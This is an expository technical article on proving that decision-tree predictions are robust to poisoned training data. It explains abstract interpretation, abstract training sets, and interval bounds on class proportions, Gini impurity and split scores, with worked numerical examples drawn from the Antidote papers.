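# Abstract interpretation of decision-tree learning over poisoned training sets

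## Poisoned training data, decision trees and the property to be proved

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples that a machine-learning system learns from. An attacker who adds a few records to a training set can change what the trained model predicts, and whoever trains the model usually cannot tell which records are bad. For decision trees, a simple and widely used kind of model, researchers have found a way to prove that a given prediction does not depend on such records. They run the learning algorithm once on a symbolic object that represents every training set the attacker might have started from, then check whether every tree the run could produce gives the input the same label. Running a program on descriptions of sets instead of single values is called abstract interpretation, a technique that comes from software verification.

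*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presented Antidote, the first tool of this kind, which handles an attacker who has added points to the data. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended it to Antidote-P, which also handles wrong labels and missing records.

### Attacks on training data

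In targeted poisoning, the attacker cares about one prediction, or a handful, and may leave the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who might tamper with training data so that the resulting model approves their own loan. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has separate headings for targeted poisoning, availability poisoning (which degrades the model overall), model poisoning (which tampers with the model itself) and backdoor poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data, and the model learns to associate it with a label of the attacker's choice. Inputs without the trigger get their usual labels.

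Outsiders can tamper with training data that comes from crowdsourcing or online repositories. Drews and colleagues cite two attacks from the earlier literature. In one, the attacker adds malicious samples to the training set of a malware detector; in the other, a small number of added images lets someone get past a face-recognition system. Both attackers only add records, which is often all an outsider can do to a public collection, so addition is a natural case to treat first.

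Most work on proving properties of machine learning has dealt with attackers who alter the input after training, rather than the training data. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, found that most methods verify trained models and only a few address training or data preparation. When the attacker alters the input, one fixed model must be checked on a neighbourhood of inputs. Under poisoning, the input is fixed and the model varies, because each possible training set may produce a different model.

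### Pointwise robustness

Write T for the training set that the defender actually holds, L for the learning algorithm and x for the input whose label matters. L(T) is then the trained model, and L(T)(x) is the label it gives to x. Write Δ(T) for the perturbed set, which contains all training sets that could have existed under the assumed tampering. The input x has pointwise robustness if

for all T′ in Δ(T): L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x).

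Meyer and colleagues use a slightly different wording, requiring every model to give x the same label. The two definitions are equivalent because T itself belongs to the perturbed set. Under both, the trees learned from different training sets may differ in every test they contain, as long as they all give x the same label.

Everything now depends on what goes into Δ(T). For an attacker who has added at most n points, Drews and colleagues use

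Δₙ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n },

that is, every subset of T that lacks at most n of its points. The number n is the poisoning budget. It may seem odd to model addition by removal, but the reason is that the defender sees the data only after the attack. Let C be the clean data, which nobody has in isolation, and let P be the attacker's points, at most n of them. The defender holds T, which is C and P together. Taking P out again would recover C. The defender does not know P, though, and so has to consider every group of up to n points that might be P and take each out in turn. One of the datasets that result is C. If all of them give x the same label as T does, then C does too, and the attack did not change this prediction, whatever points it consisted of. If there was no attack at all, C is simply T, which also belongs to the set.

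Most members of Δₙ(T) never existed as anybody's training set. They are in there because the defender cannot rule them out.

A proof over Δₙ(T) considers subsets of T, so it addresses poisoned points that may already have been added to the data. It does not show whether an attacker could flip a prediction by adding n points to a clean dataset later. That would require considering supersets of T, and there may be infinitely many of these because a new point can take any feature values. Meyer and colleagues define separate perturbed sets for inserted points and for flipped labels, and these need their own calculations.

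### How the learner chooses a split

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Each test, or predicate, checks a property of the input, such as whether a feature is at most 10. The input goes left or right depending on the result, and the leaf it reaches gives the label. Drews and colleagues chose trees partly because people can read them and partly because industrial models such as random forests and XGBoost build on them. Tree learners are also typically deterministic, which makes them easier to analyse than learners that rely on random steps.

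Finding the best possible tree would require trying every sequence of predicates. Learners in the style of CART (Classification and Regression Trees), the algorithm that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, instead choose the best single split of the current data, divide the data accordingly, and repeat this on each part without revisiting earlier choices. In the version that Antidote analyses, a branch stops growing when all its points have the same label, when no predicate separates them, or when it reaches a preset depth.

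To say which split is best, the learner needs a measure of how mixed the labels are. For each class i, take its share of the data:

pᵢ = (number of points in T with label i) / |T|.

The Gini impurity of T adds up one term per class:

Gini(T) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This equals the probability that two points drawn at random from T, with replacement, have different labels. It is zero when all labels agree, and with two classes it peaks at 1/2 when they are evenly balanced. Now let a predicate φ divide T into the points A that pass the test and the points B that fail it. The score of φ weights the impurity of each part by its size:

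score(T, φ) = |A| · Gini(A) + |B| · Gini(B).

The learner picks the predicate with the lowest score among those that leave neither part empty. Meyer and colleagues use the same formula and call the result the "cost".

Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 points on a line, at the values 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The points at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black and the other seven are white. The only predicates are thresholds x ≤ c for whole numbers c, which give twelve different splits. Many thresholds are interchangeable. For example, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 5 divide the points in the same way because no point has the value 5.

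For the test x ≤ 10, nine points pass, seven white and two black, so their Gini impurity is 2 · (7/9) · (2/9) = 28/81, about 0.35. The four points that fail are all black and have impurity zero. The score is 9 · 28/81 + 4 · 0 = 28/9, about 3.1. Moving the threshold to x ≤ 11 adds a third black point to those that pass, which raises their impurity to 2 · (7/10) · (3/10) = 0.42 and the score to 10 · 0.42 + 3 · 0 = 4.2. Drews and colleagues print about 3.2 instead of 4.2 for x ≤ 11, and the version of the paper in *Communications of the ACM* repeats the figure, but the ranking is the same either way. The table compares these two splits with some of the others, using the same formula.

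| Predicate | Points that pass | Points that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 white, 1 black | 7 white, 5 black | 5.83 |
| x ≤ 4 | 3 white, 2 black | 4 white, 4 black | 6.40 |
| x ≤ 8 | 5 white, 2 black | 2 white, 4 black | 5.52 |
| x ≤ 9 | 6 white, 2 black | 1 white, 4 black | 4.60 |
| x ≤ 10 | 7 white, 2 black | 0 white, 4 black | 3.11 |
| x ≤ 11 | 7 white, 3 black | 0 white, 3 black | 4.20 |
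| x ≤ 12 | 7 white, 4 black | 0 white, 2 black | 5.09 |

The first row shows why the weighting is needed. The predicate x ≤ 0 produces one pure part, but that part contains only one point, and the other twelve points are nearly as mixed as before.

With a depth limit of one, the tree has a single test, x ≤ 10. Each leaf takes the majority label of its training examples. The tree therefore classifies inputs up to 10 as white, since 7/9 of the examples in that leaf are white, and inputs above 10 as black.

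### What a proof covers

Suppose the budget is n = 2 and the input is 5. Drews and colleagues observe that x ≤ 10 is still a best split whichever two points are removed. The left leaf then holds at least five white points and at most two black ones, so the tree always classifies 5 as white and the input is robust.

The label of the input 11, by contrast, can change when a single training point is removed. Many learners place a threshold halfway between neighbouring values in the data. On the full dataset that threshold is 10.5, so 11 goes right and is classified as black. Deleting the training point at 11 leaves 10 and 12 as the neighbours on either side of the gap. The threshold moves to 11, so the input satisfies x ≤ 11 and is classified as white, even though the score of the best split has not changed. If the learner is restricted to whole-number thresholds, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 tie after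 the deletion. The label of 11 then depends on how the learner breaks the tie, so a proof has to allow for every way of breaking it.

Robustness is therefore a property of each input, not of a dataset or a learner. A tool can certify one input, or prove that the property holds there, and fail to certify another a few units away. For a whole dataset, one can report the share of test inputs that the tool certifies at a given budget.

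Robustness also does not imply correctness. The input 4 goes to the left leaf and is classified as white after any two deletions, for the same reason that 5 is, but the training point at 4 is black. A proof would establish only that poisoning within the budget did not cause the white label. Meyer and colleagues note that their own tool certifies robustness, not accuracy, and may certify an input that the model will always get wrong. They add that a user who misjudges the kind or amount of tampering gets a proof about the wrong datasets. A certificate for n guarantees nothing if the attacker added n + 1 points.

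A proof for a clean input does not extend to the same input with a backdoor trigger added. Suppose an attacker has planted pictures of ones that carry a small mark in the corner and the label "seven", and a tool certifies a clean picture of a one. Adding the mark to that picture changes its feature values, so it may follow a different path through the tree to a different leaf. A user could run the analysis on the marked picture itself, and success would prove that the planted points, up to n of them, made no difference to its label. But someone who certifies a test set in advance does not know the trigger and will have no marked pictures in the set. A high share of certified test inputs is therefore no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

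### The cost of retraining

The obvious way to check the property is to build every dataset in Δₙ(T), train a tree on each, and compare the labels. For a dataset of |T| points the number of trees is

C(|T|, 0) + C(|T|, 1) + … + C(|T|, n),

where C(m, k) counts the ways of choosing k things out of m. With 13 points and n = 2 this comes to 1 + 13 + 78 = 92. That is a manageable number for a computer, if already tedious for such a small example. With 1,000 points and n = 10, it is about 10²³. A machine that trained a million trees a second would need some three billion years. And 1,000 points is not much data: for a set of 13,007 handwritten digits and n = 50, Drews and colleagues put the count at about 10¹⁴¹.

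Random sampling cannot prove robustness. If deleting random points and retraining changes the label, the prediction is not robust. But if no label changes in a million attempts, nearly 10²³ datasets remain untested, and an attacker would not choose points at random. We cannot count on finding an efficient exact method either. For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the robustness of a prediction is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it in general. This result does not by itself extend to trees, but it suggests how hard these questions can be.

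Many of the 92 datasets are effectively repeats, however, because the learner works with counts, and it makes no difference which particular white point is missing from a leaf. In the 13-point example, the left leaf can lose zero, one or two points, each white or black, so six combinations of counts cover all 92 trees. Larger datasets can produce too many distinct cases to check one at a time, but it is possible to bound them.

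### Running a program on sets of values

Abstract interpretation is a general method for computing such bounds. Cousot and Cousot introduced it in the late 1970s, and industry uses it on software that must not fail. For example, according to Urban and Miné, the Astrée analyser checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms.

The simplest descriptions are intervals. Suppose a program receives a number y known only to lie between 2 and 5. The interval [2, 5] represents every number in that range. If the program computes y + 1, the analysis adds 1 to each endpoint to get [3, 6], which covers the results of infinitely many possible runs.

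Branches are harder. Let the program set z to 10 if y is greater than 4, and set z to y otherwise. Some values of y take the first branch and some take the second, so the analysis follows both. The first gives [10, 10] and the second gives [2, 4]. To carry on with a single description it has to merge the two, and this operation is the join. For intervals the join takes the smaller of the lower ends and the larger of the upper ends:

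[l₁, u₁] ⊔ [l₂, u₂] = [min(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)].

Here the result is [2, 10]. It contains every value that z can take. It also contains 7, which z never takes, because an interval cannot represent the gap between 4 and 10.

The interval [2, 10] is enough to prove that z is never more than 10. It is also true that z is never 7, but the analysis cannot prove this because 7 lies inside the interval.

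The analysis is sound, meaning it never leaves out a possible outcome, so whatever holds for everything in the description holds for every real run. It is also incomplete, because it fails to prove some things that are true. Each description a stands for a set of concrete values, written γ(a), and each operation f in the program has an abstract counterpart f#. The counterpart is sound if f(v) lies in γ(f#(a)) whenever v lies in γ(a). If each step is sound, the steps in sequence are also sound, so the analysis of the whole program can be proved sound one operation at a time.

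Arithmetic can lose precision, as joins do. Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), has a small network that computes −x and adds x to it, so the answer is always 0. If x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0], and adding the two intervals gives [−1, 1]. The interval calculation doesn't record that both terms come from the same x, so it allows both to take their smallest values at once. Richer descriptions can represent such links. Zonotopes, which express several quantities in terms of shared variables, return exactly 0 in this example. More precise descriptions usually take more computing time, and Antidote uses plain intervals for its numbers.

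As Urban and Miné explain, Rice's theorem rules out a fully automatic tool that decides correctly for every program whether it meets its specification, so some incompleteness is unavoidable in general. With a poisoning budget of n removals, however, Δₙ(T) is finite, and retraining on every set in it would give the exact answer. The only obstacle is the amount of computation, so the analysis gives up completeness here only to gain speed.

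For poisoning, the analysis can therefore return one of two verdicts, "robust" or "don't know". A "robust" verdict is a proof, but Urban and Miné caution that people across the field usually establish soundness with pen and paper, and that both the argument and the code that implements it can contain mistakes. A "don't know" verdict may mean that some dataset in the perturbed set changes the label, or only that the descriptions became too imprecise during the analysis, and the user cannot tell which from the verdict alone.

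An interval can represent the possible values of a class proportion, a Gini impurity or a score. But the learner's input is a dataset, and an interval cannot represent a set of datasets.

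## One dataset and a number that stand for every possible training set

The learner's output is also hard to describe. Trees learned from different members of the perturbed set can differ in their tests, the order of those tests and their depth, so a description of all of them would have to represent a set of branching structures. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) consider this a non-trivial problem in program analysis, and they avoid it by not building trees.

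### Following one input

Drews and colleagues describe a path through a decision tree by its trace, the sequence of test results from the root to a leaf together with the leaf's label. The depth-one tree for the 13 points has two traces, ([x ≤ 10], white) and ([x > 10], black). An input satisfies exactly one trace of any tree, so a proof about the input 5 needs only the trace that 5 satisfies.

DTrace, the learner that Antidote analyses, computes just that trace. It takes a training set T and an input x, and it keeps three things as it runs: the current training set, the most recent predicate φ, and the sequence σ of test results so far. At the start φ has a null value, written ⋄, and σ is empty. DTrace then repeats these steps up to d times, where d is the depth limit:

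1. If all points in T have the same label, stop.
2. Set φ to the predicate with the lowest score on T, among those that leave neither part empty. If there is no such predicate, set φ to ⋄ and stop.
3. Keep the points of T that lie on the same side of φ as x, and discard the rest.
4. Add the result of the test to σ: φ if x passes, "not φ" if it fails.

The learner then labels x with the most common class in what remains of T. With the 13 points, the input 18 and d = 1, the learner picks the test x ≤ 10. Since 18 fails the test, the learner keeps the points at 11, 12, 13 and 14. All four are black, so it labels 18 black.

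An ordinary tree learner would also process the nine points on the other side. Skipping them does not affect the result for 18, because the split at each node depends only on the points that reached that node. As long as both learners break ties in the same way, DTrace gives x the same label as the full tree. Running DTrace once for each training point would recover the whole tree, since every leaf holds at least one training point. But an analysis of DTrace proves something about only one input, so the user has to repeat the analysis for each new input.

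Drews and colleagues let DTrace pick any option when predicates tie on score or classes tie at the end, and their analysis covers every choice. A certificate therefore holds whatever tie-breaking rule an implementation uses.

The analysis can also drop σ, the sequence of tests, because the label depends only on the final training set. It must still describe the current training set and the most recent predicate. The learner chooses from a finite set of predicates, so the analysis lists those the learner could have chosen and merges two lists by taking their union. Training sets need a new kind of description.

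### The abstract training set

An abstract training set ⟨T, n⟩ consists of a dataset T and a whole number n no larger than |T|. It stands for every subset of T that lacks at most n points:

γ(⟨T, n⟩) = Δₙ(T).

In the example, a computer stores the 13 points, T, and the budget, n = 2. This pair stands for all 92 possible training sets. Every operation in the analysis works directly on T and n, without listing the datasets.

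At the start of the run, ⟨T, n⟩ represents exactly the perturbed set Δₙ(T), because Drews and colleagues chose this form of description to match the attack. If Antidote fails to certify an input that is robust, it must have lost precision during the run.

Most collections of datasets do not have this form. Suppose the analysis had to describe just two datasets, T without the point a and T without the point b. Any description that covers both must include a and b in its dataset and have a budget of at least 1. The tightest is ⟨T, 1⟩, which stands for |T| + 1 datasets, namely T itself and T with any one point removed. The notation cannot express that only a or b might be missing, mark some points as trustworthy, or require that exactly n points are missing instead of at most n.

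To compare descriptions, the analysis uses an ordering. One abstract training set is below another if

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ exactly when T₁ ⊆ T₂ and n₁ ≤ n₂ − |T₂ \ T₁|.

The subtraction is needed because every subset of T₁ already lacks the points in T₂ that are not in T₁. Those points count toward the n₂ that may be missing, so n₁ can be at most the remainder. For example, let T₁ be the 13-point set T without the point at 14. Then ⟨T₁, 1⟩ ⊑ ⟨T, 2⟩, because a dataset that lacks the point at 14 and at most one other lacks at most two in all. But ⟨T₁, 2⟩ is not below ⟨T, 2⟩, because it includes datasets that lack three points of T.

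This ordering agrees exactly with containment of the sets of datasets. If the two conditions hold, any dataset in γ(⟨T₁, n₁⟩) lacks at most |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁ points of T₂, which is no more than n₂. Conversely, suppose γ(⟨T₂, n₂⟩) contains everything in γ(⟨T₁, n₁⟩). It then contains T₁ itself, so T₁ ⊆ T₂. It also contains T₁ with n₁ points removed, which lacks |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁ points of T₂, so that sum cannot exceed n₂. (A footnote in the conference version has the inequality between the budgets reversed; Drews and colleagues give it correctly in *Communications of the ACM*.)

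### Keeping one side of a split

Write T↓φ for the points of T that pass the test φ. When DTrace keeps the points that pass, the abstract counterpart is

⟨T, n⟩↓#φ = ⟨T↓φ, min(n, |T↓φ|)⟩.

If x fails the test, the analysis applies the same rule with "not φ" in place of φ. It filters the one stored dataset, as the ordinary learner would, and carries the budget over.

To see that this is sound, take any training set T′ in Δₙ(T). Its restriction T′↓φ is a subset of T↓φ, and the points of T↓φ that it lacks are the points of T that are missing from T′ and pass φ. T′ lacks at most n points of T, so T′↓φ lacks at most n points of T↓φ. It also cannot lack more points than T↓φ contains. Hence T′↓φ belongs to the new description.

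For one predicate and one side, the rule also adds nothing extra, because every dataset in the new description comes from a possible training set. If S is a subset of T↓φ that lacks at most n of its points, then adding all the points of T that fail φ gives a dataset that lacks only the points S lacks. That dataset belongs to Δₙ(T), and restricting it by φ gives S back.

In the 13-point example, the left side of x ≤ 10 has nine points. With n = 2, the new description stands for 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 datasets. These are exactly the left sides of the 92 original datasets. There are fewer left sides because many of the originals differed only in which points above 10 were missing.

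The minimum matters when a part has fewer points than the budget. The right side of x ≤ 10 has four points, so a budget of six becomes four. This cap does not change which datasets the description covers, because at most four points can be missing from a set of four, but it keeps the number meaningful in later arithmetic. Meyer and colleagues use the same restriction for added points but leave out the cap. Their formula puts the size of a part between |T| − k and |T|, where k is the budget. Here that range would be −2 to 4, which is still sound but wider than necessary.

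Once the budget reaches the number of points on x's side, the description includes the empty dataset, because the attacker might have added all of those points. The analysis then cannot prove any label, even if all the points have the same one.

This step can still lose precision, because the new description does not record why the learner chose φ. Suppose φ has the lowest score only when a certain point p on x's side is missing. The restriction ⟨T, n⟩↓#φ still covers datasets that contain p, even though the learner would have split those differently. This does not happen in the 13-point example, because x ≤ 10 is a best split for all 92 datasets.

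### Joining two descriptions

If several splits could be best, restriction produces several abstract training sets, and Antidote may have to merge them to carry on with a single description. The join is

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁)⟩.

The dataset has to be the union because T₁ and T₂ are among the datasets to cover. The budget has to grow because a subset of T₁ may lack every point that is only in T₂.

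Counting missing points proves that the join is sound. Let T′ be a dataset in γ(⟨T₁, n₁⟩). T′ is a subset of T₁, and therefore of the union. The points of the union that T′ lacks are the points of T₁ missing from T′, of which there are at most n₁, and the points of T₂ that are not in T₁, of which there are |T₂ \ T₁|. The total is at most |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁, which is one of the two quantities in the maximum. The same argument with T₁ and T₂ swapped applies to any dataset in γ(⟨T₂, n₂⟩). The join therefore covers every dataset that either description covered.

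Drews and colleagues give a small example with three points. They join ⟨{x₁, x₂}, 2⟩ with ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 2⟩. The union is {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Nothing in the smaller dataset is missing from the larger, which gives 0 + 2 = 2. The larger dataset has one point that the smaller lacks, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. The result is

⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 3⟩.

The budget must rise to 3, although both descriptions had a budget of 2, because ⟨{x₁, x₂}, 2⟩ includes the empty dataset, which lacks all three points of the union. The join is exact in this case. The description ⟨{x₁, x₂}, 2⟩ covers the four subsets of its two points, and ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 2⟩ covers every subset of the three points except the empty one. Together they cover all eight subsets, as does the join.

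A join usually adds datasets that neither of its inputs stood for. For example, ⟨{x₁, x₂}, 0⟩ and ⟨{x₁, x₃}, 0⟩ each stand for a single dataset, because their budgets are 0. Their join is ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 1⟩, which stands for four datasets: the original two, {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and {x₂, x₃}. The last two may not arise in any possible run of the learner.

No other formula for the join could avoid the extra datasets, because they come from the form ⟨T, n⟩ itself. Suppose some ⟨T₃, n₃⟩ is above both ⟨T₁, n₁⟩ and ⟨T₂, n₂⟩. Then T₃ contains the union of T₁ and T₂, and n₃ is at least the number of points in T₃ outside that union plus the larger of the two sums in the join's budget. By the definition of the ordering, the join is below ⟨T₃, n₃⟩, so it is the tightest description of this form that covers both cases.

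The more the two datasets differ, the less precise their join is. If T₁ and T₂ have m points each, none in common, and a budget of n each, their join has 2m points and a budget of m + n. More than half of the points in the join may therefore be missing, even when n is small. Antidote's Disjuncts version avoids this loss of precision by keeping the cases separate, but it then has more cases to process.

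Intersecting two abstract training sets is simpler than combining them. Either no dataset belongs to both ⟨T₁, n₁⟩ and ⟨T₂, n₂⟩, or the datasets that belong to both are exactly those of a third abstract training set. Its dataset is the intersection of T₁ and T₂, and its budget is the smaller of n₁ − |T₁ \ T₂| and n₂ − |T₂ \ T₁|. Drews and colleagues give this formula but do not need it, because the analysis only combines abstract training sets.

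### The whole budget at every level

Restriction shrinks the dataset but doesn't change the budget n unless the cap applies. If a split divides T evenly, n is twice as large a share of the half containing x as it was of T. After d even splits, the share is 2ᵈ times what it was at the root.

How much this matters depends on the majority class's lead. With two classes, the label is sure to stay the same after removing up to n points only if the majority class leads by more than n. If it leads by exactly n, removing n of its points produces a tie, and the learner may return either label. In a part with m points, where m is larger than n, the majority class therefore needs a share above 1/2 + n/(2m). The table applies this to a training set of 800 points that splits evenly each time, with a budget of eight.

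| Splits so far | Points on x's side | Share that 8 points make up | Majority share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1% | above 50.5% |
| 1 | 400 | 2% | above 51% |
| 2 | 200 | 4% | above 52% |
| 3 | 100 | 8% | above 54% |
| 4 | 50 | 16% | above 58% |
| 5 | 25 | 32% | above 66% |

After two more even splits, x's side would have only six or seven points. The budget would cover them all, so the analysis could not certify any input there.

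But a split usually also makes the labels more uniform, which makes the majority harder to reverse. In the 13-point example with n = 2, the budget is 15% of the whole dataset, 22% of the left side and 50% of the right side. Both sides are still safe once the learner has chosen x ≤ 10, because the left has seven white points and two black, and the right has four black points and no white. Before the split, there were seven white points and six black, so removing two white points would have reversed the majority. Whether extra depth helps or hurts certification therefore depends on how quickly the parts become pure compared with how quickly they shrink.

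The whole budget has to carry over to x's side of the split. Some of the poisoned points probably lie elsewhere, but nobody knows where they are, so a proof has to cover the case in which they are all on x's side. Halving the budget at the split would be unsound. With n = 2 in the 13-point example, it would leave a budget of one on the left and miss the possible training set that lacks the white points at 7 and 8. An attacker who wants to change one prediction would also have good reason to put all the poisoned points where that input ends up.

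The attacker has a single budget of n points for the whole tree. Any point missing from a part deep in the tree is also missing from the original dataset, so the total number of missing points along x's path never exceeds n.

Allowing n removals on each side of a split is too generous only when a calculation involves both sides. If all n removed points come from the left, none come from the right, and vice versa, but separate descriptions of the two sides do not record this. Similarly, Antidote may fail to certify one input on the left and another on the right because n removals could change either label, even if no single attack with n points could change both. A low share of certified inputs therefore does not mean that one attack could change all the remaining predictions.

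Within a single run, the connection matters when the analysis scores a candidate split, because the score is the sum of the weighted impurities of both parts. Meyer and colleagues calculate this sum with the full budget of n on each side, so it allows for up to 2n missing points in total, even though no dataset in the perturbed set lacks more than n.

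## Ranges for class proportions, impurity and split scores

Class proportions, impurities and split scores depend on which points are missing from the training set, so Antidote replaces each with an interval that contains every value it could take. Each step uses the intervals from the previous one, so any unnecessary width carries through to the score.

A program can calculate class proportions, impurity and split scores using only the number of points of each class on each side of a split. Research on machine unlearning, which means removing someone's data from a trained model without retraining it in full, relies on the same fact. *DynFrs* (2024) uses trees that compare only a few random thresholds per feature, usually 5 to 20. It stores the statistics for each candidate split and updates them in constant time when a sample is removed. An unlearning program knows which sample is being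 removed, but a proof of robustness has to cover every choice of up to n samples, so it needs bounds on the counts.

### Class proportions

Let c be the number of points in T with a given label. After at most n removals, this count lies between max(0, c − n) and c, and the size of the dataset lies between |T| − n and |T|. The simple rule of Drews and colleagues divides one interval by the other:

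[max(0, c − n), c] / [|T| − n, |T|].

Interval division gives a lower bound of the smallest numerator divided by the largest denominator, and an upper bound of the largest numerator divided by the smallest denominator. The proportion therefore lies between max(0, c − n)/|T| and c/(|T| − n). If n equals |T|, every point might be missing, and the rule returns [0, 1] for each class.

The left side of x ≤ 10 has seven white points and two black. With n = 2, the simple rule gives [5/9, 1] for the proportion of white and [0, 2/7] for black. The white proportion can never fall as low as 5/9, because that fraction divides the white count after two removals by the total before any removals. Removing two white points leaves five white points out of seven, so the lowest possible proportion is 5/7, or about 0.71.

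The optimal rule keeps the count and the size together. A class is at its rarest when all n missing points belong to it, and at its most common when they all belong to other classes. Either way |T| − n points remain, which gives

lower end = max(0, c − n) / (|T| − n),

upper end = min(c, |T| − n) / (|T| − n).

The minimum in the upper end covers the case where fewer than n points belong to other classes, so the proportion can reach 1. Each end is the class proportion in some dataset in γ(⟨T, n⟩), so any narrower interval would be unsound. For the nine points on the left, the optimal rule gives [5/7, 1] for white and [0, 2/7] for black. Antidote implements this rule, which appears in a footnote to the conference version of the paper.

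The difference is larger for a part whose labels all agree. The right side of x ≤ 10 has four black points, and whichever two are missing, the rest are black, so the optimal rule gives [1, 1] for the proportion of black points. The simple rule gives [2/4, 4/2], or [0.5, 2]. Even with the upper end capped at 1, this interval allows half of the remaining points to be white, although none are.

The choice of rule can also decide whether Antidote certifies an input. Antidote does so if, at the end of the run, the lower end of one class's interval is above the upper end of every other class's. Suppose the final part has six white points and two black, with a budget of three. At least three white points and at most two black ones remain, so the label is always white. The optimal rule gives white at least 3/5 and black at most 2/5, so Antidote certifies the input. The simple rule gives white at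 least 3/8 (0.375) and black at most 2/5 (0.4), so the intervals overlap and Antidote can't certify it.

With the optimal rule, all the proportions in this comparison have the same denominator, |T| − n. The comparison therefore tests whether the leading class has over n more points than every other class, which is exactly the condition for the label to be safe. Any imprecision in the verdict must come from earlier steps.

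Meyer and colleagues give a formula for removed points that agrees with the optimal rule when there are two classes. With three or more, the formula as printed can exceed the budget, because the upper end for a class allows up to n removals from each of the other classes. For example, a part might have 8, 4 and 4 points in its three classes, with a budget of 3. For a class of four, the formula removes three points from each of the other two classes and gets 4/10, but three removals in total can raise its share only to 4/13. The lower end for the largest class is 5/13, or about 0.385. This is below 0.4, so the formula cannot prove the label, even though the largest class always keeps at least five points. The formula is still sound, because its interval is never too narrow.

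### Impurity

Each class adds p(1 − p) to the Gini impurity. If p lies in [a, b], then 1 − p lies in [1 − b, 1 − a], and multiplying the two intervals gives

[a(1 − b), b(1 − a)].

Both Antidote and Antidote-P add these products over the classes. On the left side of x ≤ 10, white contributes [5/7, 1] × [0, 2/7] = [0, 2/7], and black contributes [0, 2/7] × [5/7, 1] = [0, 2/7]. The impurity is therefore [0, 4/7], or about [0, 0.57].

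That is impossible, since Gini impurity with two classes never exceeds 0.5. For these nine points, its maximum is 20/49, or about 0.41, when two white points are missing. The interval calculation overshoots because it treats p and 1 − p as independent. It gets the upper end for white by multiplying p = 1 by 1 − p = 2/7, although no single p satisfies both. The sum −x + x becomes too wide in interval arithmetic for the same reason.

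For each class, if p lies in [a, b], the interval computed for p(1 − p) is just as wide, because b(1 − a) − a(1 − b) = b − a. But the true value of p(1 − p) hardly changes when p is near 1/2, so the calculation loses the most precision when the labels are evenly mixed. For example, the right side of the predicate x ≤ 3 has four white points and five black. Its impurity stays between 0.41 and 0.5 after any two removals, but the interval calculation gives [0.24, 0.82].

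A tool could avoid this loss with very little extra computation. Since p(1 − p) rises until p = 1/2 and then falls, its exact range over [a, b] can be found from its values at a and b, and its peak of 1/4 if 1/2 lies between them. On the left side of x ≤ 10, this gives [0, 10/49] for each class and [0, 20/49] for the sum, which is the true range. With three or more classes, the range for the sum could still be too wide, because adding the terms separately ignores that the proportions must add up to 1. Meyer and colleagues suggest tightening their bounds with a more complex description than intervals, but leave this to future work.

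### Scores

Let A and B be the points of T that pass and fail a predicate φ. The interval version of the score is

score#(⟨T, n⟩, φ) = [|A| − n, |A|] · Gini#(A) + [|B| − n, |B|] · Gini#(B),

where Gini# is the interval impurity and the usual cap applies to each side's budget.

Neither paper gives these intervals for the 13-point example. The figures below come from applying the published formulas to it, with n = 2 and the optimal proportions. The true ranges come from checking every combination of removals.

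| Part | White and black points | Possible sizes | Interval impurity | True impurity | Size × interval impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 7 and 2 | [7, 9] | [0, 0.57] | [0, 0.41] | [0, 5.14] |
| x > 10 | 0 and 4 | [2, 4] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| x ≤ 3 | 3 and 1 | [2, 4] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 4] |
| x > 3 | 4 and 5 | [7, 9] | [0.24, 0.82] | [0.41, 0.5] | [1.71, 7.35] |

Adding the two sides gives the predicate x ≤ 10 an abstract score of [0, 5.14] and x ≤ 3 an abstract score of [1.71, 11.35]. The true ranges are [0, 3.11] and [3.75, 5.94], so x ≤ 10 always has the lower score. But the abstract scores overlap, so this comparison cannot rule out x ≤ 3. Even with proportions capped at 1, the simple rule for proportions would raise the upper end for x ≤ 10 to 8.57, partly because it no longer shows that the four black points are pure.

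Some of the extra width comes from treating p and 1 − p as independent, and some from treating the size of a part as independent of its impurity. The left side of x ≤ 10 reaches its highest impurity, 20/49, only when two white points are missing, which leaves seven points. Even with the exact impurity range, the interval product would multiply that impurity by the full size of nine, giving an upper end of 9 · 20/49, or 3.67. The true maximum is 3.11, which occurs when no points are missing from the left.

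Giving each side the full budget of two removals loosens the lower end for x ≤ 3. Removing the left side's one black point reduces its contribution to 0, and removing two white points from the right side reduces its contribution to 20/7, or about 2.86. Doing both would take three removals. With only two, the lowest possible total is 0 + 3.75, from removing the black point on the left and one white point on the right.

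The next table corrects these problems one after another, starting from the interval calculation.

| Calculation | Score of x ≤ 10 | Score of x ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic with optimal proportions | [0, 5.14] | [1.71, 11.35] |
| With the exact impurity range for each side | [0, 3.67] | [2.86, 6.50] |
| With size and impurity also calculated together | [0, 3.11] | [2.86, 5.94] |
| With one budget shared between the sides | [0, 3.11] | [3.75, 5.94] |

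For both predicates, most of the excess comes from p and 1 − p. The budget does not affect x ≤ 10, because its right side has zero impurity no matter which training examples are missing.

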